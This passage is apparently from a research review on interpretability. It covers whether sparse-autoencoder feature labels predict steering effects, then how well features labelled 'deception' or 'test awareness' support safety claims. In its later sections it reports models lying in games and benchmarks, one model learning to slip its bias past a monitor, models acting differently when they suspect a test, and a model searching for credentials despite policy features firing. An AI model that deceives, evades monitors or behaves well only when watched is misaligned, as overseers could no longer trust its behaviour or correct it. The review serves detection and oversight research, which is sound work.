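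About 60 percent of the features had an output score below 0.01 and were removed. For most features, then, even very strong steering barely raises the probability of the tokens they should promote according to the projection. This is not a failure rate for labels, because the score tests a list of projected tokens and never uses a written description. A feature could have an accurate description, even of its output, and still fail because its effect isn't to promote particular words. This is especially likely in early layers, where many later layers process the change before the output and where projections onto the vocabulary are known to be hard to interpret.

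The output score was still useful for choosing features. Arad and colleagues steered the model on 50 short prompts and counted how often the listed tokens appeared in the text. The tokens appeared on average 0.5 to 0.6 times per text across all features, and 1.1 to 1.4 times for features with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference. We would expect some agreement, because the output score and the count are based on the same 20 tokens.

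*AxBench* is a more independent test, because its judge rates whether the text includes the concept. The scores below are for Gemma-2-9B. LoRA fine-tunes the model by training a small set of added weights. ReFT-r1 is a steering method that *AxBench* introduced. The difference in means is a direction computed from texts with and without the concept.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Asking in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |
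| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE features, as *AxBench* reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The same, with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

On *AxBench*, filtering features improves steering 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31 when Arad and colleagues compare it with their own unfiltered rerun. The two- to threefold improvement they report holds only against the published scores. Their rerun scored higher than those even without a filter, which they attribute to a different sample of instructions or an unstable judge. The filtered average also leaves out concepts that the SAE can't steer because their features were removed, while the scores for LoRA and prompting include every concept.

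Liu and colleagues later tested the output-score filter on 500 pairs from Gemma-2-2B, using the average steering score at every share of features retained. Their own filter, which has a language model judge from intervention evidence whether a feature can be steered, did 30.5 percent better than the output-score filter and 23.2 percent better than no filter. If both percentages refer to the same measure, the output-score filter did about 6 percent worse than no filter. Its gain on the larger model may therefore not carry over to other models or layers.

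*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) came close to LoRA's score by using a supervised procedure to select and label features. The effects of the chosen features also matched their labels surprisingly well, even when only the interpretability-based parts of the procedure were used. This suggests that the poor scores in *AxBench* reflect how its labels were matched to features as much as whether SAEs contain features that can steer.

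### Why recordings can't settle what an intervention will do

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that more text or a better statistic cannot, in general, close the gap between what activates a feature and what the feature does.

Picture a model whose state is two numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, that are equal on all natural text: (1, 1), (4, 4), (7, 7). Suppose that the output is

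$$x_2 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

On natural text the bracket is always zero, so the output is 1, 4 or 7 whatever the value of $c$. If a researcher steers the model by raising only the first number, from (4, 4) to (5, 4), the output changes by exactly $c$. It rises by 1 if $c$ is 1, falls by 3 if $c$ is −3, and stays the same if $c$ is 0. Models with different values of $c$ produce the same activations and outputs on every natural input, and in all of them the first number correlates perfectly with the output. No amount of natural text can therefore show which model the researcher has.

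More generally, when an intervention shifts the model's state, on average, in a direction that isn't a combination of the differences between observed states, the observed activations and outputs don't determine the size or sign of its effect. Neither does any statistic computed from them, including correlations, differences in means and probe weights.

The proof assumes that the model's response could include any additional linear term that can't be detected on natural text. Someone who knew enough about how networks compute could rule out some of these terms. More importantly, a researcher who has the model's weights can, instead of guessing, compute the gradient, which is how fast the output changes as each number in the state changes. This takes one backward pass per prompt.

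The condition is easy to meet in practice. Guo and colleagues compared prompts only within groups that had the same task, answer and length, and no group in the evaluation data had more than 11 prompts. Eleven prompts give at most ten independent differences, while the states contain hundreds or thousands of numbers. For the typical steering direction, nearly all of the change lay outside what the prompts covered. A larger sample would cover more directions, so this result describes the experiment, not natural text as a whole.

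They then measured how much the problem matters in GPT-2, Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B, using one SAE per model and tasks such as naming a country's language. They used an existing statistical method to choose features whose activations were related to the model's confidence in the right answer, which gave 756 feature-task pairs. The label tested for each pair is the claim "this feature matters to this answer", rather than a phrase.

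For each pair, the researchers ablated the feature and compared the actual change in the answer's probability with two predictions, one from the gradient and one from a probe fitted to the feature's direction at the last token. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the sign of the change in 91 to 97 percent of cases, depending on the model, and the probe did so in 17 to 35 percent.

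The probe can score below the 50 percent expected from a coin toss without systematically predicting the wrong direction, because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of no change as wrong. The probe makes many such predictions because it reads only the last token, while the ablation removes the feature at every token. For about a third of the pairs in GPT-2 and the Gemma models, the gradient predicted a noticeable effect and the probe predicted almost none. Nearly all of the features in those pairs never fired on the last token. Probes that averaged over all positions mostly fixed this problem but still overstated the effects.

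Steering on the last token rules out that explanation, but the probe's predictions were still poor. For small changes, the gradient's prediction was almost exactly right, while the probe's was typically between 130 and 400 times too large. These features had large probe weights, which makes an overestimate more likely. The gradient was less accurate for large changes. At five times a feature's maximum activation, its prediction was off by more than half for most pairs, so it can replace a trial run only when the intervention is small.

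Rankings used to choose a feature also often miss the most effective one. For 28 combinations of model and task, Guo and colleagues checked whether each ranking's top feature was the one with the largest actual steering effect at about its maximum activation. It was in 16 combinations when ranking by gradient, 3 with the original statistical method, and 1 when ranking by probe weight.

This result is compatible with that of Huang and colleagues, whose correlation ranking worked well on an easier question. They tested whether a large group of neurons chosen by correlation affects the answer more than a random group. Correlation can select more of the neurons that matter and still be useless for predicting the size or sign of any one unit's effect.

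### Features that never fire for their own concept

Bal's July 2026 audit used a small artificial model whose true concepts were known, so Bal could count a more basic failure. Some features never fired when their matching concept was present, although they could still steer the model. For each of the 22 concepts the model represented well, Bal found the SAE feature with the most similar direction and presented the concept alone 500 times. Bal called the match "causally inert" if the feature never fired, in which case ablating it can't change anything.

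In the first run, 2 of the 22 matches were inert in a well-trained SAE and 17 of 22 in a deliberately poor one. The 17 are 77 percent of all the matches, but Bal's summary reports them as 77 percent of the features that pass a standard test for a good match, a cosine similarity of at least 0.90. SAEs with the same settings as the poor one found a match that good for only about a tenth of the concepts, and Bal mentions only one inert match that passed the test.

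Bal then retrained both SAEs with stricter control over randomness. This time 18 of the poor SAE's matches passed the bar, and 3 of them were inert, so its rate of inert matches evidently depends on the training run. In the good SAE, all 22 matches passed and 2 were inert, as before. Those 2 had cosine similarities of 0.9997 and 0.9998, so a stricter bar would not have caught them. Checking whether each feature fires at all would have caught them with almost no extra work.

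Whether these labels count as wrong depends on how they are used. In the second run, steering the five inert features changed the intended concept 143 to 310 times as much as it changed the other concepts on average. But none of the five would have activated if used to detect its concept.

Bal also audited an SAE for GPT-2 small, a model whose true concepts are unknown. For each of 83 concepts, he wrote 8 prompts that contained it and 8 that didn't, then estimated the concept's direction from the difference between the two sets. He also lowered the threshold for a match to 0.5. Only 7 matches passed, and 1 of them was inert. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of inert matches could plausibly be from under 1 percent to 58 percent.

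Among the matches that did fire, ablating the feature typically moved words for its own concept only 1.6 times as much as words for the other concepts across the seven, compared with 134 times for the good artificial SAE. Bal also found that a single GPT-2 feature was the closest match for eight different concepts, including law and astronomy. A low rate of inert matches is therefore weak evidence that the remaining labels are right.

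### Matching descriptions to steered text

A catalogue usually describes a feature with a phrase based on the text that activates it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested whether such a phrase also fits what the model writes when the feature is amplified. They gave the model three open-ended prompts, such as "I think", and steered it with the feature at four strengths to produce 12 short texts. To keep the strengths comparable, they adjusted each one until it changed the model's next-token predictions by a fixed amount. They repeated this with two random features, then gave GPT-4o mini the description and asked which of the three sets of texts it matched.

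For about 2,080 features of SAEs on Gemma-2-2B's residual stream, the judge chose correctly 49.2 percent of the time when descriptions came from activating text, 56.5 percent when they came from VocabProj, and 54.9 percent when they came from TokenChange.

A judge that guessed would be right a third of the time, so 49.2 percent is less than it appears. Suppose that a share $k$ of the descriptions let the judge recognise the right set, and that it guesses for the rest. Its success rate is then

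$$s = k + \frac{1-k}{3}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = \frac{3s-1}{2}$$

With $s = 0.492$, $k$ is about 0.24, which would mean the judge could tell what steering would do from only about a quarter of the descriptions. The VocabProj figure gives 0.35, still a minority. The calculation is rough because a description can also partly inform the judge or mislead it.

The 2026 SAEExplainer study by He and colleagues repeated the test on newer descriptions, using a newer judge and 300 features from each of two layers in three models. The trained explainer works from the feature's direction, while the others work from text. The numbers are percentages of correct choices.

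| Model and layer | Neuronpedia's default | Neuronpedia with GPT-5 | Trained explainer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 20 | 62.7 | 63.3 | 71.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B, layer 31 | 57.3 | 64.0 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 15 | 69.3 | 70.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, layer 25 | 69.0 | 75.7 | 77.0 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 10 | 64.0 | 62.0 | 67.7 |
| Gemma-2-27B, layer 22 | 33.0 | 40.0 | 38.3 |

With 300 features, each figure has a margin of error of five or six points, so most of the differences between the two Neuronpedia columns are too small to mean much. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, switching to a stronger explainer, GPT-5, raised the score on a test of what activates the feature from 62.7 to 77.0 percent, but raised the output score by less than a point. GPT-5 was given the same evidence as the weaker explainer, and that evidence was about inputs, so its descriptions improved mainly on inputs.

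At layer 22 of Gemma-2-27B, the default descriptions did no better than guessing on outputs and also did badly on inputs. He and colleagues suggest that features in middle layers are harder to describe. A description can fail the output test because it is wrong or because steering the feature has no recognisable effect on a short text. The test can't distinguish these cases, and both may be common in such a layer.

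The test is lenient in that the two rival sets come from random features. These usually concern something very different, so a description can pass even if it also fits many similar features.

Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, define a graded measure instead, which they call faithfulness. They steer a unit at several strengths and have a language model judge what share of the resulting texts contain the described concept. If $R_{\max}$ is the highest share at any strength and $R_0$ is the share with the unit set to zero, then

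$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{\max(R_{\max} - R_0,\ 0)}{1 - R_0}$$

If the concept appears in 10 percent of texts with the unit off and in 40 percent at the best strength, the score is 0.3/0.9, or 0.33.

Taking the best strength and ruling out negative scores both push the measure upwards. Suppose a unit has no effect, the concept turns up in 10 percent of texts anyway, and the researcher generates 20 texts at each of six strengths. By luck alone, the concept will usually appear in three or four of the 20 texts at the best strength, and the average score will be about 0.1. A low faithfulness score is therefore evidence of an effect only if it exceeds the score of shuffled descriptions. Boggust and colleagues used the measure on 100 features per layer to compare their formulas with English descriptions, but they report statistical tests only for other measures.

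*FADE* also suggests that researchers can't avoid the problem by keeping only high-scoring descriptions. For neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Puri and colleagues compared the top tenth by simulation score with the full random sample. The high-scoring descriptions were only marginally better for generating text that activated the neuron, and the neurons' strongest activations were less exclusive to the described concept. If a high simulation score doesn't establish what makes a neuron fire, it is a weak basis for claims about the neuron's effects.

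Descriptions do much better when an agent writes them from the effects of an intervention and revises them. Liu and colleagues score an output description by the share of the total increase in token scores that falls on tokens fitting the description, minus a penalty for fitting tokens that became less likely. On 100 features, their agent averaged 66.7 percent, compared with 27.8 percent for TokenChange. The agent found input and output descriptions that both passed for 215 of the full set of 250 features, and failed on one or both for the other 14 percent.

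That is the lowest failure rate for written descriptions in any of these studies, but it also comes from the test most favorable to the descriptions. The agent had up to ten rounds to repair a description that failed, and it was graded on changes in token scores, the same kind of evidence it had used to write the description. A second language model agreed with 87.1 percent of the pass-or-fail decisions on outputs. That agreement supports the grading but doesn't show that the description would hold on new prompts.

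### Why there is no overall failure rate

| Study | Label tested | Intervention and comparison | Units | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Written descriptions of neurons | Group swaps, against random neurons | Neurons for four concepts | No better than random, except for numbers |
| *AxBench* | Concepts paired with SAE features | Steering, against prompting | 1,000 pairs in two layers | 0.14 to 0.19, against about 1.07 |
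| Arad and colleagues | Tokens projected from the feature | Strong steering, against no steering | 6,800 features | About 60% below an output score of 0.01 |
| Guo and colleagues | Relation to the right answer | Ablation, against gradient predictions | 756 feature–task pairs | Sign right in 17–35% for probes, 91–97% for gradients |
| Bal | Direction closest to a concept | Ablation, with known concepts in the artificial model | 22, 18 and 7 matches above the bar | 2, 3 and 1 inert |
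| Gur-Arieh and colleagues | Descriptions from activating text | Steering, against two random features | About 2,080 features | Judge right in 49%, chance 33% |
| He and colleagues | Neuronpedia's default descriptions | Steering, against two random features | 300 features in each of six layers | Judge right in 33–69%, chance 33% |
| Liu and colleagues | Input and output descriptions revised by an agent | Steering, graded by changes in token scores | 250 features | 14% failed at least one test |

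Only the tests by Gur-Arieh and He are similar enough to compare. With the same correction for guessing, they imply that a description written from activating text lets a reader predict the effect of steering for between zero and about 54 percent of features, depending on the model and layer. This range is the closest the evidence comes to a general rate, and it applies only to steering SAE features that were described from their inputs.

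Averaging the other figures would mix different kinds of failure. A feature can fail Arad's test because its projected tokens don't appear, even if its written description is right. It can fail Bal's test because it never fires, even if it steers perfectly. A wrong sign in the ablations by Guo and colleagues is a wrong prediction about one answer and doesn't involve a description.

The pass marks differ just as much. By chance alone, a judge choosing among three sets is right a third of the time, and a prediction of a sign is right half the time. A match in Bal's audit fails only if the feature never fires in 500 trials. Arad's 60 percent depends on a threshold the researchers chose, and a threshold of 0.1 would have removed more features.

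The studies also drew their units from different populations. Arad and Gur-Arieh sampled features at random from every layer, Guo and colleagues used features that a statistical method had already selected, and Bal's largest sample comes from a model with 32 concepts. Several studies used the same family of SAEs on Gemma 2, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent tests. Pooling the results would give most of the weight to Arad's 6,800 features, and the score behind Arad's 60 percent doesn't use written descriptions.

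## Labels for deception and test awareness in safety claims

The label "deceptive", unlike "plural nouns", depends on the speaker's beliefs and aims as well as on the text. Researchers still want the label because a model that meant to mislead its developers could behave well whenever they were watching. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) gives this as a reason to look for deception in a model's activations.

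If a customer-service model writes "Your order shipped on Monday" while the parcel is still in the warehouse, at least four things may have happened.

| | What happened | Does the model believe the sentence? | Is it trying to mislead the customer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error | The shipping database was wrong | Yes | No |
| Instructed lie | The company told the model to write this about every late order | No | Perhaps, or it may only be following instructions |
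| Role-play | The customer asked it to play a dishonest clerk in a sketch | No | No |
| Strategic deception | The model is trying to prevent a cancellation | No | Yes |

A dataset that marks false statements would give all four cases the same label. Marking only statements the model knows to be false would exclude the honest error, but the other three cases would still share a label.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the most serious risks come from strategic deception, by which they mean systematic attempts to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. They also argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception. Without clear examples, nobody can test whether a "deception" feature, or any other detector, responds to it.

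### A lie told to the President

In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of model honesty, the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents under the White House. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the building's regular power cuts could explain any gaps in the security records. The President arrives and asks whether the documents are still secure.

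When Smith and colleagues gave this scenario to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model first described its own upright posture and steady voice, then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK's procedure labels the answer dishonest because it contradicts a fact in the prompt. But the stage directions suggest that the model may have read the prompt as a request to write fiction. If so, the false assurance was a character's line, not an attempt to deceive the user.

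To test this reading, the researchers asked several Google models whether MASK's system prompts looked like prompts they would receive in real use. All except Gemma judged most kinds of MASK prompt much less plausible than prompts from real developers. Gemini often guessed an AI safety researcher when asked who would write such prompts. The researchers acknowledge that the questions themselves may have raised the suspicion, so the answers don't prove what the model assumed while it was answering the President.

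The doubt matters because other researchers have used MASK to evaluate deception detection. A test set might contain 100 labelled lies, of which 90 are fiction and 10 are strategic, and honest examples that contain no fiction. A probe that detects only fiction would then flag 90 percent of the labelled lies but none of the strategic ones.

MASK's labels can also miss lies. In another scenario, a church's staff know about a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether they are aware of any rodents. The model said yes, then made up reassuring details, such as that the rodents stayed well away from the sanctuary. MASK checks only whether the model lied about the staff's awareness, so it labelled the answer honest. A language model that judged the whole transcript labelled the answer deceptive, and such disagreements were common. Smith and colleagues note that MASK was designed mainly to compare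 how often different models lie, and errors in individual labels do less harm in such comparisons.

### Why beliefs and aims are hard to establish

Deception in animals and people ranges from fixed traits to deliberate bluffing. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. A dog may whine at the door when it only wants to play in the garden, because whining has worked before. If it keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit rather than reasoning about the owner's beliefs. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent believe something false.

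With language models too, it can be hard to tell whether misleading behaviour is deliberate or a reflex. If researchers train a model to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice, it may have no aim concerning Alice. In a harder case, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, using rewards that favoured certain nationalities and a monitor that penalised any mention of nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor did not detect. It may have planned to hide the reason, or only learned a reflex for describing some applicants harshly. Smith and colleagues think the reflex is more likely because the training was so narrow, but say that only further investigation could tell.

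Prompts can also change what a model believes. When Smith and colleagues gave Gemini a realistic system prompt saying that it was Qwen, Alibaba's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. When they told it to *pretend* to be Qwen, it stopped as soon as they said it could stop role-playing. After the realistic prompt, "I am Qwen" looks more like an honest error than a lie, though a dataset might label it a lie because Gemini gives a different answer elsewhere.

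Researchers can guess at an animal's motives, such as hunger or fear, and work out its beliefs from its actions. They know much less about what a language model wants, if it wants anything. In an ordinary conversation, the model also only makes statements, so when two of them conflict, researchers have no other actions from which to tell which one it believes.

### Ways round the labelling problem

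Smith and colleagues considered several workarounds and found them helpful but incomplete. Researchers could look for known falsehoods instead of deceptive intent, which would give them many more examples, but they would still have to establish what the model believes. They could also label transcripts from the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers. That works well when the model writes that it intends to deceive. But a transcript in which the model deceives without writing about it would be labeled honest, so a probe could do well on the dataset by detecting talk of deception.

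Researchers can sometimes train a model to hold a false belief, which would give them a known starting point. They then have to check that the model holds the belief, and they lose the easiest check if they also train the model to conceal it. Detectors trained on simple lies may also work on strategic ones, but testing this would require the missing examples of strategic lies.

The paper's proposals include varying a scenario to see whether the model's behaviour changes with what its target knows, running extra tests to rule out role-play, and studying agents whose actions can contradict their words. It also suggests games between two equally skilled players, only one of whom has a lie detector. If that player wins well over half the games, the detector works to some extent, and researchers can learn this without labelling any statements. They would need to repeat the test in other games,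 because a detector trained on one game might only have learned which role tends to lie.

*Four Bridges* (2026) describes a multi-agent game in which one player has private information. When the researchers told the other players that somebody had this information, without saying who, deceptive behaviour fell from 90 to 0 percent in GPT-5.6 Sol and from 100 to 18 percent in Claude Opus 5. This suggests that the models adjust to what other players know rather than deceiving regardless of it, though a direct question from another player might also trigger a trained habit of honesty. The original version of the game had only one run in the category "Misled", so most of the behaviour counted as deceptive there was presumably silence, which a detector built to find false statements would miss.

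### "Deception" features during a game of lies

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) checked whether features with deception labels fire when a model lies. They adapted a party game in which a secret leader wins by hiding their allegiance. They gave the model a made-up history of the game, told it that it was the leader, and had other players demand to know its allegiance. All 38 models lied at least once in 2 to 30 trials each.

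The labels came from automated descriptions in public SAE catalogues. In a Gemma model, features labelled "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" did not activate during most of the lies, and only one labelled "secrecy in interactions" activated reliably. DeLeeuw and colleagues then steered Llama 3.3 70B using features from the interpretability company Goodfire. They tested more than 100 deception-related features, and neither the lowest nor the highest setting stopped the model from lying about which side it was on. Suppressing a feature labelled "bananas" did stop it from mentioning bananas. They concluded that automated labels fail to detect or control strategic dishonesty, and called the findings preliminary.

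The result is a serious problem for using these features to detect when a model is lying, but the labels may still describe text accurately. A feature may fire correctly on stories about betrayal but not on the lie "I am a Snail", which doesn't mention betrayal. Catalogue labels rarely distinguish features that fire on the topic of deception from features that fire when the model deceives. The experiment also can't show whether the lies were strategic, since lying was part of an assigned role in a game.

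Steering can reduce deception in other games. In *Four Bridges*, a method called StTP cut deceptive behaviour from 67 percent to 35, 4 and then 0 percent as its strength increased, while honest behaviour rose from 6 to 92 percent. The failure in *The Secret Agenda* may therefore be due more to the features chosen by their labels than to an inability of steering to affect deception.

DeLeeuw and colleagues had more success without labels. They gave a Llama model 149 prompts that tempted it to trade on inside information, and its SAE activations separated the responses that made the trade from the refusals. The features that differed most concerned quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. One would expect these features if the activations reflected only whether the response contained a trade. In the scenario on which the prompts were based,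 the lie comes after the trade, when a manager asks the model whether it had inside information.

### "Deception" features and reports of experience

In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing*, Berg, de Lucena and Rosenblatt (2025) used similar labels to study a question about AI welfare. They told Llama 3.3 70B to focus on its own focusing, then asked whether it was subjectively conscious. While it answered, they steered it with two to four Goodfire features whose labels concerned deception or role-play. The model said yes in 48 of 50 trials when they suppressed the features and in 8 of 50 when they amplified them.

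Berg and colleagues reasoned that if the model claimed experience only to play a part, amplifying role-play should have produced more claims. It produced fewer, so they suggested that models may be role-playing their *denials* of experience. They don't claim that the models are conscious.

To check whether the features govern honesty in general, the researchers steered the model on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. The model scored 0.44 with the features suppressed and 0.20 with them amplified. But a wrong answer may be an honest error, because a model can repeat a misconception that it believes. Steering can also lower accuracy simply by disrupting the model, and the main text reports no control with random features.

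One of the features Berg and colleagues steered is labeled "Tactical deception and misdirection methods". In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw and colleagues steered a feature with the same label in the same model, and the model kept lying. If suppressing that feature made the model more honest in general, some of the lies should have stopped, so this result is another reason to doubt that it does. The comparison isn't decisive, because different features can share a label and a model may treat lying in a game differently from lying about itself.

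Berg and colleagues raise two further explanations. The model might have learned to write about experience from human authors without representing this as role-play, in which case role-play features would not be evidence about whether its claims are true. Steering might also weaken the model's trained habit of denying consciousness. As evidence against this second explanation, they found that the same steering had little effect on responses to requests for violent, sexual or other content that models learn to avoid, and produced no claims of experience after their control prompts. They acknowledge that steering could still interfere with part of the training.

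Even if a perfect honesty feature showed that the model believes what it says about its experience, the belief could still be false.

### Features labelled as awareness of being tested

If a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested, its test results are misleading. Anthropic therefore looks for this suspicion inside its models and reports the results in system cards, which it publishes with new models. The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* was the first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability. *Tim Hua's Shortform* says that SAE features related to evaluations fired more often as that model's later training went on, and that the researchers then used these features to steer the model. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, an essay on interpretability methods, reports that subtracting an "eval-awareness" direction raised the model's misalignment score from 0 to 8 percent.

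If a model behaves worse when its representations of test awareness are inhibited, that may not mean it had been behaving well only because it was being tested. The Claude Opus 4.6 system card, as quoted in the commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*, reports that in a similar experiment, inhibiting these representations modestly increased misuse and cooperation with harmful system prompts, with limited effects on other tests. The card suggests that the model may be somewhat more willing to help with misuse in real deployment. It also offers another explanation, that considering whether a conversation is a test is part of how the model recognises misuse, and would protect it in real conversations too.

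The explanations imply different labels. If the same features fire just as strongly when real users make harmful requests, "suspicious request" would describe them better than "test awareness", and suppressing them would remove a safeguard that the model also uses outside tests. According to the commentary, it shouldn't be hard to check how the features respond to real users' requests. The steering mainly reduced the awareness that the model put into words and had little effect on awareness it didn't express, so the experiment can't show how a wholly unsuspecting model would behave.

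Anthropic has also used labelled features to monitor training. *Section 4b*, an unofficial summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, describes an automated pipeline that sampled transcripts during training and used features for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores the model), deception, test awareness and distress. *White-Box Interpretability*, from the same summary, lists labels such as "strategic manipulation" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". A reviewer might confirm strategic manipulation from the model's actions, but not guilt or shame.

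The effect of such a feature can differ from what its label suggests. *Split Personality* (bigsnarfdude, 2026) discusses a case from the card in which features for "security risks" and "policy violations" fired while the model was searching for credentials, and the model carried on. At low strength, these features made a forbidden act more likely by introducing the idea, and at high strength they had a different effect. A monitor can use them to decide which transcripts to check, but someone who amplified them slightly to make the model more careful could make its behavior worse.

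Different measures of test awareness can disagree. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* notes that the model expressed more awareness than its recent predecessors, while data from Petri, an automated auditing tool, suggested the opposite. Anthropic seemed confident that Petri was wrong. *Construct Validity of Claude Opus 4.8's System Card* argues that the card underestimates test awareness, and that its evaluators come largely from the same model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic reported that the model's internal representations largely distinguished tests from real use, but that the effects on behaviour had so far been modest. A representation can distinguish two kinds of transcript without being a suspicion that the model acts on.

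### Translating activations into text

A newer approach does without a fixed catalogue of features. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two language models together. A "verbalizer" receives the internal state $h$ at one token and writes a description of it. A "reconstructor" reads only the description and produces an estimate $\hat h$ of the original state. Training rewards the pair for making the estimate accurate, which the researchers measure as the fraction of variance explained:

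$$\text{FVE} = 1-\frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\hat h\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average state and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over many tokens. Always guessing $\bar h$ scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. Initial training of both models on summaries of text brings the score to about 0.3 or 0.4, and full training raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This objective rewards descriptions that help the reconstructor, whether or not they are true. For a passage about a historical dynasty, the verbalizer may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The false detail probably lowers the reward only slightly if it still leads the reconstructor to the right dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that such errors usually match the passage's theme, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

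Researchers can check claims about the input by reading it, and they can test some claims about plans by intervening on the model. When Claude Opus 4.6 had to complete a rhyme for "grab it", the description of its state mentioned "rabbit". The researchers edited the description to refer to a mouse and its rhymes, passed both versions through the reconstructor, and steered the model with the difference between the results. The steering worked about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

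Because neither check can establish what the model believes about being tested, the researchers compared texts that should make it more or less suspicious. *Claude Knows When You're Testing It*, a summary of the work, reports that the tool detected unexpressed test awareness in fewer than 1 percent of real user transcripts and in 16 to 26 percent of safety evaluations. The signal fell when the researchers made test prompts more realistic.

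We would expect these results if the tool detects suspicion, but the style of the test prompts could also produce them. Test prompts often sound artificial, and the model's state will carry traces of that style. The verbalizer is a language model that has learned what tests look like, so it might turn those traces into "this is a test" even if the original model had not identified the prompt as a test. More realistic prompts would lower the signal under either explanation. In a stronger check, the researchers steered the model's test awareness up and down, and the signal moved as expected, but this check depends on the steering direction being labeled correctly.

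In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says it has become more urgent for Anthropic to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring methods that inspect activations directly. Reading what models write may catch fewer problems, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

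### Audits that confirmed a label by other means

Investigators can use a label to decide where to look even when it is too uncertain to support a conclusion. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case the model replied in Russian, and the translated activations suggested that it had become fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. The prompt mentioned vodka, but the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. In five transcripts, each involving a different language, the language appeared in the translated activations well before the model began to write in it.

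Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then found faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with replies left in the original language. Anyone with access to the data can confirm this without trusting the tool. The faulty data is a likely cause that developers can fix, but it doesn't prove that the model held a belief about the user.

Audits of deliberately altered models provide another check, because the researchers know what they have hidden. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* describes an exercise in which researchers trained a model to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers and to conceal this. Even without access to the training data, AI agents that could read translated activations found the cause more effectively than agents that could not. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026),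 the labelled units were ordinary neurons, chosen partly by their automated descriptions. The neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in altered models. They also generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches did, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

Such audits give good evidence that a tool can help find a planted behaviour. They are weaker evidence about strategic deception that arises on its own, since a planted habit of concealment may be closer to a learned response than to a deliberate attempt to mislead. Researchers also need to check the label against the model as it was before the deceptive training. *43 SAE Features Differentiate Concealment from Confession* made that comparison and found that some of the features associated with concealment reflected language patterns the model already had, which the training had only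 amplified.

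## Choosing a verification standard for a safety claim

How much testing a label needs depends on how it will be used. If the label "requests for malware" is wrong, a researcher using it to decide which transcripts to read first wastes an afternoon, but a developer using it to argue that a model is safe to release could end up releasing a dangerous model.

### Grading the evidence by claim

Lamsiyah and colleagues, whose survey covers 138 studies of SAEs up to October 2026, grade the evidence separately for four kinds of claim.

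| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
|---|---|---|---|
| The description fits the feature | Selected examples that fire it | The description predicts which unseen texts fire it and which don't | It also holds up on near misses and separates the feature from similar ones |
| The feature predicts something | A correlation in the training data | It predicts on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | It works in new settings, against rivals with the same supervision, after checks for confounding and leaked answers |
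| The feature is part of the mechanism | It fires along with the behaviour, or an edit without proper controls changes the behaviour | A targeted intervention has the predicted effect | The effect survives controls for meaning and reconstruction error, and tests of other pathways |
| The feature can control a task | A few chosen successes | An improvement over a baseline, with side effects measured | Matched baselines, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

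Each grade applies to one claim in one setting, so the same paper can have stronger evidence for a description and weak evidence for a mechanism. The grades don't set numerical thresholds, such as how many near misses are enough. The table also has no row for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous property, which is often the claim a release decision depends on.

Weak evidence is enough to suggest a hypothesis, as long as everyone knows it's weak. For example, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a study of how AI agents use tools, bases its feature labels on each feature's strongest examples and presents the labels as an aid to following its results, not as definitive names.

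A monitor needs a measured miss rate and false-alarm rate on new cases that resemble real use. It also needs a comparison with a plain probe trained on the same labelled examples. Lamsiyah and colleagues advise starting with such a probe when the target is already known. They find a sparse autoencoder (SAE) more compelling when researchers want to explore, or to answer many questions using the same set of features.

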